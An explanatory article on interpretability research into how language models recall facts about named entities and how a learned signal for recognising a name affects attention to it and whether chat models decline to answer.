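# How recognising a name affects what a language model recalls and whether it declines to answer

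## How a language model recalls a fact about a person, and how researchers look inside

Large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude can answer many questions about people, films and cities without consulting a search engine. Training has left the facts in the model's weights, the fixed numbers that govern its computation. Ask such a model which sport Michael Jordan plays and it answers basketball. Ask about somebody who does not exist, and it may make up a sport, or it may reply that it has no information on that person. Part of the difference seems to lie in whether the model recognises the name. Early in its processing of a question, its internal activity differs between entities it can recall facts about and entities it can't. (An entity is any named thing a question is about.)

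Researchers have proposed that this recognition signal may change how strongly later parts of the model draw on the name when they retrieve a fact, and that in models trained for chat it may suppress a default tendency to decline to answer. Both proposals rest on an account of how a model recalls facts that researchers had mostly worked out by the end of 2023.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the question "Which sport does Michael Jordan play?", "Michael" and "Jordan" are usually one token each. A rarer name is split into several tokens. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Pietro Mennea, which becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea".

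The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends it through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model in many of the early experiments, has 48 of them. Each layer computes two updates and adds them to the vector:

x_new = x + a + m

Here a comes from the layer's attention heads and m from its MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Each layer only adds to the vector at each position, so the vector is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It uses these probabilities to pick one token of the answer, then repeats the procedure for the next.

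Directions in the residual stream can represent properties. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) compares these directions to sliders. One slider might represent "plays basketball", and each attention head or MLP that writes to the residual stream can move it up or down.

Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value from the residual stream. It takes the dot product of each position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and converts the results into weights that add up to one. It then computes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by another matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at the querying position. The key at "Jordan" therefore affects how much attention that position receives, while the value determines what information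 a later position gets by attending to it. So a recognition signal could change how much attention a name receives without changing any stored fact.

An MLP works on one position at a time. Leaving out some technicalities, it computes

m = W_out σ(W_in (x + a))

where σ is a simple nonlinear function. The first matrix tests for patterns in the residual stream and the second writes something in response. In Beckmann's idealised example, the first matrix responds when "Michael" and "Jordan" are both present, and the second then adds "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player". Real models are messier, because they spread each property over many neurons and use each neuron for many properties.

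### From the name to the answer

With these parts, the standard account of factual recall has three steps.

1. Gathering: early attention heads bring information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", the last token of the name. This position is the entity token.
2. Enrichment: MLP layers at the entity token add facts that go with the name, such as basketball, the NBA and Chicago.
3. Extraction: later attention heads, working at the position where the answer is about to appear, attend back to the entity token and copy the sport across. These are attribute extraction heads.

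The experiments behind this account mostly used sentences for the model to complete, such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". A transformer of this kind processes each token using only that token and the ones before it, so its processing at the entity token can't depend on which fact will be needed later in the sentence. This is a good reason to expect enrichment to add many facts at once.

The idea goes back to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), in which Meng, Bau and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL three times on each of 1,000 factual statements. In the clean run, the model completed a statement such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which usually spoiled the answer. In the last run, they kept the noise but restored a single internal state to its clean value. If the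 model then answered "Seattle" again, that state had carried information needed to produce the answer.

The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state, at the name's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Meng and colleagues then restored MLP and attention outputs separately. At that token, the MLPs accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the sentence. They concluded that middle-layer MLPs recall facts at the name's last token and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the sentence.

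They also rewrote the weights of a single MLP layer so that the model would place the Space Needle in Paris. Such edits succeeded in 99.8% of cases on a standard benchmark, but fine-tuning one layer reached 99.6% on the same measure. According to Geva and colleagues, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) showed that researchers can change a fact by editing weights outside the places where tracing locates it. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where the model normally stores the fact.

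Geva and colleagues started from that discrepancy and traced how information moves through GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, using about 1,200 queries for each that the model answered correctly. When they stopped the final position from attending to the name in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. So the final position first receives information about the kind of fact required, and then receives the fact from the name. They count the arrival of the relation ("plays the sport of") as a separate step and do not list gathering separately, but the two accounts are compatible.

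To measure enrichment, the researchers read the vector at the entity token as if it were the model's final output and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For Joe Montana in GPT-J, these included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens for an entity also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. Cancelling the early MLP updates in GPT-2 cut that share by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for cancelling the attention updates.

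Extraction occurred in 68.2% of the GPT-2 queries, meaning that the eventual answer was the top token in the update from at least one attention layer. Before extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the vector at the entity token, so the heads were selecting it from among many candidates. But nearly a third of correct answers did not show this pattern, and because the samples included only correct answers, the study could not show what happens with a name the model does not know.

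Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact Finding*, studied the early layers most closely, using 1,500 athletes and Pythia 2.8B, an open research model. For athletes with two-token names, they could reduce the early computation to two attention layers, which bring the first name to the surname, followed by five MLP layers. After these layers, a simple linear readout recovered the athlete's sport. The researchers spent six or seven months of full-time effort but could not work out how the neurons in the five MLP layers perform the lookup. They recommended treating these early layers as a black box that turns a name into a set of attributes.

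### How the account has changed

The broad outline has held up, though the details have held up less well. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports the same two sites, early layers at the name and middle-to-late layers at the last token, in every language model it covers. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found gathering and extraction in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, two small open models from Google, and also connected recall with recognition.

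Several mechanisms contribute to extracting a fact. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) sorted the contributing heads in Pythia 2.8B by where their effect on the answer comes from. Some heads draw almost entirely on the name, and each extracts a particular kind of fact even when the prompt asks for another. For example, given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", such a head still raises the score of "basketball". Other heads draw on the relation, so when the prompt asks for a sport, they raise the scores of many sports, whoever the person is. Mixed heads do both, and MLPs also raise the scores of many candidates of the right type. Each contribution is unreliable alone, but their sum gives the right answer the highest score.

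Early layers also contribute to extraction, at least in the related task of copying a name that already appears in the text. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) reports that layers in the second half of the model can do this copying, but that their success depends heavily on early layers having attended to the same position.

Model families seem to differ too. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran Meng-style tracing on 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* GPT and LLaMA models showed the familiar early MLP effect. In models based on Qwen, Alibaba's open family, early attention layers at the entity token mattered more, and Choe and colleagues infer that those layers store facts. An earlier result from GPT-J suggests another interpretation.

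*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), a follow-up to the work of Meng and colleagues, reports a strong early attention effect in GPT-J as well and attributes it to the model recognising the name and joining its pieces. A model that cannot join the pieces of a name will fail to recall facts about the person, wherever it stores those facts.

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, argue for a much more local mechanism than either view. They searched seven models for single MLP neurons that respond consistently to one entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the best candidates for 200 popular entities were in the first six layers. Multiplying the activation of the "Obama" neuron by −3 cut a normalised recall score for Obama from 1.0 to 0.123 and left the score for Trump at 0.996. The best candidate passed this kind of test for 131 of the 200 entities.

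They also tried the reverse by replacing the name with "X" and activating the neuron at that position. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, the right answer returned to the top five tokens in 63.3% of cases, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron. The effects were weaker in the other six models. Scaling a neuron by −3 is also a harsher change than switching it off, so that result is clearer evidence that recall can be broken at this point than of how much recall normally depends on the neuron.

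### Guessing and declining

Nothing in the three steps makes a model stop when a name is unfamiliar. A base model, which has only learned to continue text, must still assign probabilities to possible next words. For an invented athlete, enrichment should add little at the entity token, but the heads that respond to "plays the sport of" would still raise the probabilities of sports, and one sport would be the most likely next word. This is an inference from the result of Chughtai and colleagues, who did not test invented names. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) argues more generally that training a model to always guess the next word encourages hallucination, the production of fluent but false statements.

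Developers turn a base model into a chat model with further training, part of which teaches it to decline to answer. Ferrando and colleagues cite the Gemma 2 technical report, which reports that training examples that encourage refusals improved the model's factuality. They also note that the developers of Llama 3.1 documented a similar procedure. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes its training against hallucination as fairly successful but imperfect. For instance, Claude declines to name a sport for Michael Batkin, an invented person.

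Ferrando and colleagues use the term knowledge refusal for cases where a model declines to answer because it lacks information, as with a harmless question about a made-up basketball player. This differs from refusing a harmful request, such as one for instructions to make a bomb, where the model may have the information, though the wording of the two refusals can be much the same. Earlier work by Arditi and colleagues traced refusals of harmful requests to a single direction in the model's activations. This gave researchers a reason to look for a direction behind knowledge refusal, but it does not establish that the two kinds of refusal share one.

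### Tools for finding and changing a signal

A sparse autoencoder is a separate, small network that breaks a residual stream vector into parts which people can hope to interpret. Its encoder turns the vector x into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds x from the list:

a(x) = JumpReLU(x W_enc + b_enc)

x ≈ a(x) W_dec + b_dec

JumpReLU sets numbers below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt vector and the count of nonzero numbers. Each entry in the list is a latent. It has an activation, which varies with the input, and a fixed direction, which is the row of W_dec that the decoder adds in proportion to the activation. Researchers don't choose in advance what a latent stands for. They label it afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate it, which is how Ferrando and colleagues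 found latents for known and unknown entities.

Steering means adding a chosen direction to the residual stream while the model runs:

x ← x + αd

If d is the direction of a latent, steering amounts to turning that latent up or down by α. The researcher picks α and can set it outside the latent's natural range, which is the range of values it takes on ordinary inputs. If a large α changes the model's answer, then later layers respond to the direction, but this does not show that the model relies on the direction at its usual strength.

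Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another, as in Meng and colleagues' tracing experiment. Ferrando and colleagues copied activations from a prompt about a known entity (the clean run) into a prompt about an unknown entity (the corrupted run). They then measured how much of the original preference for the right answer came back, with a score of 1 meaning all of it. The copied values occur in the model's ordinary operation, but their combination with the surrounding activations may not.

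An attribution graph shows which internal features contributed to a model's output on one prompt, and by how much. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds these graphs using transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but are trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. Each unit of a transcoder is a feature. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement had the same most likely next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts.

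To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add correction terms so that the replacement matches the original output exactly. They then draw edges between features, each weighted by the source feature's activation times the strength of its connection to the target. The full graph is too big to read, so they prune it, typically removing nine in ten nodes and losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. Because a replacement can produce the right output through a different mechanism from the original model's, they check the graph by changing features in the original model and seeing whether the predicted effects follow.

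The method also holds attention patterns fixed at the values they took on the prompt. A graph can therefore show what an attention head carried from "Jordan" to the answer position, but not why the head attended to "Jordan". It can provide evidence about how recognition suppresses a refusal, but studying any effect of recognition on attention requires other experiments.

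## What it means for a model to recognise a name

Before researchers can look for a recognition signal, they need a set of names that the model recognises and a set that it doesn't. Ferrando and colleagues sorted names for Gemma 2 2B by testing it on facts about each entity, because its answers about what it knew were unreliable. When they asked whether it was sure it knew a given player or film, it leaned towards "yes" even for entities about which it got every fact wrong.

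### Known and unknown entities

Ferrando and colleagues took nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had the model complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". The missing attribute could be a player's birthplace, birth date or team, or a song's artist, album, year or genre. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the cases in between.

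Ferrando and colleagues aimed for a reasonable split rather than a perfect one, and they acknowledge that the labels can be wrong in both directions. A model might guess a city's country from the sound of the name without ever having encountered the city, or it might have learned a lot about a player but miss the few facts on the list. The standard also varies by type. The dataset has up to six attributes for a film but only three for a player, so a model has more chances to guess correctly about a film.

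These labels describe whether one particular model knows an entity, so the same player can be unknown to Gemma 2 2B and known to the larger 9B version. The "unknown" entities are still real, since they come from a database of real ones. Several other studies compare famous names with made-up ones, which are probably easier to tell apart.

### Choosing the two latents

Ferrando and colleagues then read the residual stream at the entity token, layer by layer, through sparse autoencoders. For each latent they counted how often it fired, meaning that its activation was above zero, and computed a separation score:

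s_known = f_known − f_unknown

A latent's score for detecting known entities is f_known − f_unknown, where f_known is the fraction of known entities on which the latent fires and f_unknown is the same fraction for unknown entities. For example, a latent that fires on 140 of 200 known players and 45 of 300 unknown ones would score 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55. A perfect detector of known players would score 1. The score for detecting unknown entities reverses the subtraction.

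A high score on players might only mean that a latent responds to basketball stars. To find more general latents, they computed separate scores for players, films, cities and songs, and ranked each latent by its lowest score. The table shows this ranking for two latents, using made-up numbers.

| Latent | Players | Films | Cities | Songs | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
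| B | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

Latent A is better on average but nearly useless for songs, so the rule picks B. Ferrando and colleagues also excluded any latent that fired on more than 2% of random tokens from a large text collection, because such a latent is not specific to names. From the remaining latents across all layers, they chose the one with the highest minimum score as the known-entity latent, and they chose the unknown-entity latent in the same way.

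In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the best separation scores rise through the early layers, peak around layer 9 and then level off. The latents that work across all four types are also mostly in the middle layers. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) identifies the two best latents as latent 7957 in layer 13, for known entities, and latent 11898 in layer 15, for unknown ones.

### How well the latents detect recognition

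The known-entity latent fires on "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-entity latent fires on "20 Angry Men". "Yellow Submarine" and "Turquoise Submarine" are a similar pair. Both titles in each pair end in the same word, so the latents can't be responding to that word alone. Attention must already have brought in information from earlier in the title, as it does in the gathering step of factual recall.

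Ferrando and colleagues picked those examples by hand. For a more systematic check, they tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, which the models should not recognise. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity latent fired on 53% of the titles and the known-entity latent on 6%. The figures were 55% and 22% in Gemma 2 9B, and 76% and 13.4% in Llama 3.1 8B, where they had repeated the search for latents.

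The differences are in the expected direction in all three models, but the Gemma 2 2B figures also mean that at least 41% of the titles activated neither latent. Ferrando and colleagues concede that some titles may have appeared in the training data anyway. Even so, an inactive unknown-entity latent is poor evidence that the model recognises a name.

Che and Li measured the same weakness on 800 entities that had played no part in choosing the latents. They used AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random pair of one known and one unknown entity in the right order, so guessing scores 0.5. The known-entity latent scored 0.874 and the unknown-entity latent 0.745. A detector that uses the whole residual stream may do much better. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) report an AUROC of 1.000 for telling invented names from real ones in the chat version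 of the same model. Their task was different, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but each latent probably captures only part of the recognition signal.

### Frequency, facts and truth

A model is more likely to recognise a name that appeared often in its training data, but recognition is not the same as frequency. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, sorted subjects into three groups by their Wikipedia page views and tested the language model LLaMA-3-8B on facts about them. It answered correctly for 5% of the least viewed group and 52% of the most viewed. But even in the most viewed group, 34% of the answers were errors that depended little on anything the model associated with the name.

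The content of the training text matters as well as the amount. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports that models represent a relation such as "capital of" more cleanly when the pairs it links, such as France and Paris, often occur together in the training data. If a player's name appears in thousands of match reports that never mention his birthplace, a model could still fail a question about where he was born.

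Ferrando and colleagues used ordinary web text to test whether the latents only track how predictable a word is, since famous names are full of predictable words, such as "James" after "LeBron". In Gemma 2 2B, the correlation between activation and token probability was 0.067 for the known-entity latent and zero for the unknown-entity latent. But each latent fires on only about one token in 200, so a correlation over all tokens could hardly have been large. The researchers also found that the tokens on which the unknown-entity latent fires are somewhat less predictable than average, so predictability may still play a small part.

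Recognition also depends on which name the question uses. Che and Li asked the same questions about 500 entities using both a common and a rare name for each, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation BFP4F. The common names produced higher activations in the known-entity latent and raised accuracy by 11.2 percentage points. A model can evidently store facts about a game but fail to recall them when the question uses an unfamiliar abbreviation.

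Recognising a name is different from knowing a particular fact about the person. Ferrando and colleagues label whole entities, so a player counts as "known" even if the model gets his birth date wrong. *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (2024) instead labels each question as known if all of several sampled answers are right, and unknown if all are wrong. The same player can therefore have both known and unknown questions.

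The gap between recognising a name and being able to say who it belongs to can be very wide. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four sizes of Bielik, a Polish family of models, on 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Even in the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, internal activity separated the famous names from the invented ones almost perfectly. Yet when Brzezinka asked that model five times who each famous athlete was, it didn't give five answers that passed a strict judge for any of them. The larger models did so for 2, 10 and 19 of the 42. The judge was harsh, partly because it failed answers cut short by the length limit. Under a more lenient standard the four counts were 6, 16, 24 and 33, so the smallest model still recognised many athletes it couldn't reliably describe.

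A model that recognises a name can still give a false answer about it. Cheang and colleagues give the example of Barack Obama, whom models strongly associate with Chicago. This association helps a model complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" correctly, but it can also lead the model to claim that he was born there. The researchers looked for such errors by blocking attention to the name and measuring how much the output changed. Methods that detect errors from a model's internal states had AUROCs of about 0.86 to 0.93 on mistakes that made little use of the name, but only 0.48 to 0.69 on mistakes that drew heavily on it.

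Part of that difference comes from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors, since one group depends on the name by definition. But they also measured the length of the vectors at the name. For errors that depend on the name, like the Obama one, the vectors were about as long as for correct answers, while for the other errors they were around 5% shorter in the middle layers. So the early processing of the name looks much the same whether the model goes on to produce a true or a false statement about Obama.

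Ferrando and colleagues had to run a separate search to find latents that differ between right and wrong answers. They examined latents at the end of the question in chat models and excluded cases where the model declined to answer. The best latent in Gemma 2B, an earlier model, reached an AUROC of 0.732. It also activates on text about undisclosed or undiscovered facts, such as the unknown cause of a fire.

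### Whether the signal is on/off or graded

The method that found the latents is poorly suited to showing whether recognition comes in degrees. It records only whether a latent is above zero, and it excludes entities the model partly knows, where a graded signal would be easiest to see.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, designed a dataset that includes names between the well-known and the invented. It has 1,440 Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians, 240 of them invented. The 1,200 real ones are divided into ten equal groups, or deciles, by views of their Polish Wikipedia pages over 12 months. Brzezinka asked twelve models a one-sentence question about each entity and trained a simple classifier, or probe, on each model's activations to tell entities in the top three deciles from invented ones. The probe's score for a name serves as a measure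 of familiarity. The correlations below, averaged over the four kinds of entity, show how closely that score follows page views among the real names.

| Family | Models | Correlation with page views |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik, built mainly for Polish | 4 | 0.35 to 0.57 |
| PLLuM, other models with further training on Polish | 3 | 0.28 to 0.36 |
| Gemma-4, multilingual | 2 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3, multilingual | 3 | about 0 to 0.11 |

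Size doesn't explain the pattern. Qwen3's correlation stays near zero from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, while the smallest Bielik model's reaches 0.35. I would most trust the comparison between two PLLuM models and the models they started from, because architecture and size stay the same. Further training on Polish text raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. Gemma-4 and Qwen3 could still tell real names from invented ones fairly well, but their training data probably contained too little about most of these people and places for Polish page views to predict much.

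In the largest Bielik model, the share of correct answers rises along with the familiarity score, from 6% in the least viewed decile to 68% in the most viewed.

The evidence has some weak points. Page views are a rough stand-in for exposure during training, and the probe learns from popular names in the first place, which ties its score to popularity. Spelling may help it too: a classifier that saw only letter sequences could separate real from invented names with an AUROC of 0.786, against 0.859 to 0.934 for the probe in the largest model of each family. Brzezinka also took the measurements at the end of the question, not at the entity token, so they don't directly describe the latents that Ferrando and colleagues found. (A related direction did let Brzezinka steer how often one Gemma-4 model declined to answer.)

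An on/off signal could also produce the same correlation if it switched on for, say, a tenth of the names in the bottom decile and nine tenths of those in the top one. Ruling this out requires values for individual names. Che and Li report some for the unknown-entity latent, on 400 questions about unknown entities. Before the autoencoder applies its threshold, the values run from −8.0 to 31.7, with a median of 4.8 and half of them between 1.5 and 8.5. So the latent's input varies by degree, even among names with the same label. These figures don't show whether a higher value means that the model knows less about the entity.

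### Tracing recognition to neurons

Latents summarise the model's activity but do not show how the model computes it. *Localising recognition*, an online post, describes an attempt to find the computation in GPT-2 Small. The search started from five familiar two-word phrases, such as "George Bush" and "hot dog", and five odd ones, such as "Shark car". It led to a single neuron in the first layer, which gets much of its input from one attention head. When the two words belong together, the head attends almost entirely to the first word. Otherwise, the head spreads its attention over about five tokens, and the neuron receives a weaker or negative input.

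As a test, the post uses the weights of this small circuit to generate a list of phrases the model should recognise. The list includes "Tom Brady", "Hillary Clinton" and "Chicago Tribune", but also "Pope Anna", "facial clock" and "liquid fortune". The post predicts such false matches because the head can only approximate a table of all familiar pairs. Since the analysis started from ten phrases and produced a mixed list, it is at most a rough account of how recognition might begin for two-word names in one small, old model.

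## How recognition changes attention to the name

In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity and unknown-entity latents are in layers 13 and 15, a few layers before the attribute extraction heads, which copy facts out of a name. Ferrando and colleagues proposed that the recognition signal affects these heads through their keys. On this account, recognising a name changes the key at the entity token, so the heads attend to that token more than they would if the model didn't recognise the name. When the heads attend to the token less, the model would recall the facts there less reliably, even if the facts were exactly the same.

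### How a direction changes an attention weight

An attention head at the final position compares its query q with the key at every position j, which gives each position a score:

s_j = (q · k_j) / √d_h, with k_j = x_j W_K

Here x_j is the residual stream at position j, W_K is the matrix the head uses to compute keys, and d_h is the number of entries in each query and key. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights:

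w_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_i exp(s_i)

Now suppose that a direction d, with strength α, joins the residual stream at the entity token e. An earlier layer of the model might add it, or a researcher might. Leaving out one step, normalisation, which matters later, the key becomes (x_e + αd) W_K, and the score changes by

Δs_e = α (q · d W_K) / √d_h

This expression depends on the strength of the direction and on how closely the direction, once multiplied by W_K, aligns with the query. It does not include the facts already in x_e. Because W_K and the query differ between heads, the same direction can lower attention in one head and have no effect in another.

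For example, suppose the name token has a score of 3 and 20 other tokens each have a score of 0. Since exp(3) is about 20, the name gets a weight of 20 / (20 + 20) = 0.50. If the added direction lowers the score by 2, exp(1) is about 2.7 and the weight falls to 2.7 / 22.7 = 0.12, so the head copies about a quarter as much from the name as before. The same drop has less effect when a head attends almost entirely to the name. Lowering the score from 6 to 4 reduces the weight from 0.95 to 0.73.

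An edit at the entity token changes more than the head's key. The head computes its values from the same residual stream, so the edit changes what the head copies as well as how much. Layers between the edit and the head can also respond to the added direction, and earlier heads can copy some of it to the final position, where it alters the query. The key-side account is therefore a plausible explanation for a change in attention after an edit, but that change does not directly measure Δs_e.

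### The heads that copy facts in Gemma 2 2B

To find the relevant heads, Ferrando and colleagues patched activations from prompts about known entities into prompts about unknown ones. In their example, the known player is LeBron James, the model's answer for him is the Lakers, and its answer for the unknown player is the Warriors. The measure uses logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities:

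recovered = (Lakers logit − Warriors logit, after patching) / (Lakers logit − Warriors logit, in the clean run)

They applied this to the residual stream at each position and layer, and to the output of each attention head at the final position. The patterns were similar for songs, films, players and cities in both Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

In the 2B model, two attribute extraction heads mattered for all four kinds of entity, head 5 in layer 18 (L18H5) and head 3 in layer 20 (L20H3). For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, L18H5 promotes the tokens "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams, while L20H3 promotes "NBA" and "basketball". For the song "Boombastic", both heads promote "reggae". The promoted tokens also include looser associations, such as "Volkswagen" for the German town of Detmold, so these heads extract associations with a name beyond the fact the prompt asks for.

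Copying the residual stream from a known song into the run for an unknown song brings over the artist and genre along with whatever marks the song as familiar. The recovered answer could come from the artist and genre or from the mark of familiarity, so patching can't show what controls the heads' attention.

In unedited runs, the attention heads L18H5 and L20H3 both attend to the entity token more when the entity is known, and Ferrando and colleagues describe the difference as large. This is the part of their evidence that involves no intervention, so it describes what the model does on ordinary prompts. But it is a correlation, and known entities differ from unknown ones in more than whether the model recognises them.

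### Steering the attention

To test for a causal effect, the researchers steered the entity token with each latent and measured attention to the name again. The unknown-entity latent lowered attention even when the prompt was about a known entity, and the known-entity latent raised it. Attention changed more in the attribute extraction heads than in other heads. For comparison, they repeated the measurement with a random vector of the same length and with a random latent from layer 15.

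They then ran a broader version on three models, using the top three known-entity latents and the top three unknown-entity latents in each. They steered prompts about unknown entities with the known-entity latents, and prompts about known entities with the unknown-entity latents. The steering strength α was 100 for the Gemma models and 20 for Llama 3.1 8B.

For the top latent of each kind, they also used 100 prompts to compare the average change across all later heads with the change produced by each of ten random latents at the same layer and strength. The table shows how many of the ten comparisons were statistically significant in the predicted direction.

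| Model | Known-entity latent raises attention | Unknown-entity latent lowers attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The result for raising attention holds in all three models, though less uniformly in Llama. The result for lowering it fails in Gemma 2 9B, where the top unknown-entity latent had little effect beyond that of random latents. The second-ranked unknown-entity latent in that model did better, with 9 of 10 comparisons significant. Gemma 2 9B therefore seems to have a direction that lowers attention to names, but it isn't the one that best marks unknown entities. Trying several latents also makes it easier to find one that works.

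These counts are better evidence of whether an effect exists than of how large it is. The ten comparisons for each model are not independent, because they all use the same recognition latent. They also average over every head after the edit, and most of those heads have no special role in extracting facts. The evidence for a stronger effect in the extraction heads, which the proposed mechanism requires, comes from the plots for individual heads.

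### From attention to the answer

Ferrando and colleagues measured attention in these experiments but did not check whether the model failed to recall a fact when attention fell. Other work shows that recall does depend on this attention. *Paths Not Taken* (2025), a study of factual recall across languages, used the same blocking method as Geva and colleagues. Performance dropped considerably when the researchers prevented the final position from attending to the name or to the words that state the relation, and blocking in layers 10 to 20 caused the drop. The pattern was much the same for English and non-English prompts. However, a recognition signal would only reduce this attention, while blocking removes it completely.

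An experiment in *Memory Retrieval in Transformers* (2026) comes closer to isolating the keys by swapping keys, values or both between a factual prompt and a counterfactual version. Swapping only the values tended to make models answer as if given the counterfactual prompt, and swapping both did so for every prompt. Swapping only the keys didn't produce the counterfactual answer, but accuracy was only around 30% to 40%. Evidently, a model can fail to recall a fact because its keys have changed, even when the values that carry the fact are intact.

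This makes the proposed mechanism more plausible. But a full swap replaces everything in the keys, while a recognition signal would be one direction among many, so its effect might be much smaller.

### A side effect of steering

Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 normalise the residual stream to a standard size before computing keys, so adding any large vector to it weakens what was already there.

Suppose a researcher adds a vector that is at right angles to the original residual stream and twice as long. By Pythagoras' theorem, the sum is √(1² + 2²) = √5 times as long as the original. Normalisation then reduces the original content to 1/√5, or about 45%, of its former strength. A random vector of the same length, unrelated to recognition, would do the same, because in a space with thousands of dimensions it would almost always be nearly at right angles to the original.

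The effect on attention can be large. In the earlier example, if the added vector contributes nothing to the score, the name's score shrinks from 3 to about 1.34. Its weight falls from 0.50 to 0.16, nearly as far as it did when a dedicated direction lowered the score by 2.

How much this matters depends on the steering strength. To make a chat model decline to answer, Ferrando and colleagues added a vector twice as long as the residual stream, with α between 400 and 550. Those figures imply that the residual stream's length was roughly 200 to 275. At α = 100, the strength in their broader attention tests, the added vector would be about 0.36 to 0.5 times as long as the residual stream, and the original content would keep 89% to 94% of its strength. The weight in the example would fall only to between 0.42 and 0.46. The researchers don't state a strength for the plots of L18H5 and L20H3, so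 the shrinkage there could be anywhere from slight to severe.

The broader tests were also milder by another measure. Che and Li's calibration for the chat version of the model implies that α = 100 would raise the unknown-entity latent's reading by about 28. For a typical unknown name, that would put the reading just above the highest they saw in unedited runs.

Shrinkage could explain the results even though the known-entity latent raised attention, because shrinkage pulls scores towards zero, which lowers positive scores and raises negative ones. In the broader tests, the researchers tried to lower attention to known names and raise attention to unknown names. If known names tend to start with positive scores and unknown names with negative ones, shrinkage alone would move both in the expected direction.

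The random controls are essential because a random latent at the same layer and strength weakens the original content by about the same amount, so any further change in attention must come from the particular direction. The evidence for such a change is good in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, but in Gemma 2 9B the top unknown-entity latent changes attention barely more than a random one does.

### Do unfamiliar names simply hold fewer facts?

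A simpler explanation exists for the attention gap in unedited runs. A head computes its keys from the same residual stream that holds the facts. If its query matches something like "plays for a team", a name gets a high score because the early MLPs have added a team to its representation. An unfamiliar name has less information that matches the query, so it would get less attention even if the model had no separate recognition signal. Even if the head attended fully to such a name, there would be little to copy.

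Earlier research on attention and accuracy fits both explanations. *Attention Satisfies* (Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) studied Llama-2 models of three sizes on more than 40,000 prompts, including questions about basketball players' birth years. Models were more accurate when their attention heads drew more on the name. When a larger model got a question right and a smaller one didn't, the larger one also tended to draw more on the name. A classifier that used only these attention patterns predicted errors about as well as the model's own confidence did, and could do so halfway through the computation.

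Yuksekgonul and colleagues mostly measured the length of what a head copies from the name, which depends on both the attention weight and the value. If a name has a weight of 0.50 and a value of length 1, the head's contribution has length 0.50. Reducing the weight to 0.12 cuts the contribution to 0.12, and so does reducing the value's length to 0.24 while keeping the weight at 0.50. We therefore can't tell from the link between this measure and accuracy whether the head attended less to the name or the value was smaller.

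They could predict a player's popularity from the attention weights alone, taken across all layers and heads, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65 in every model. They measured popularity by the number of links on the player's Wikidata page. Heads therefore attend more to popular names, but a model also knows more facts about popular players, so either the popularity of the name or the model's knowledge of the player could explain the extra attention.

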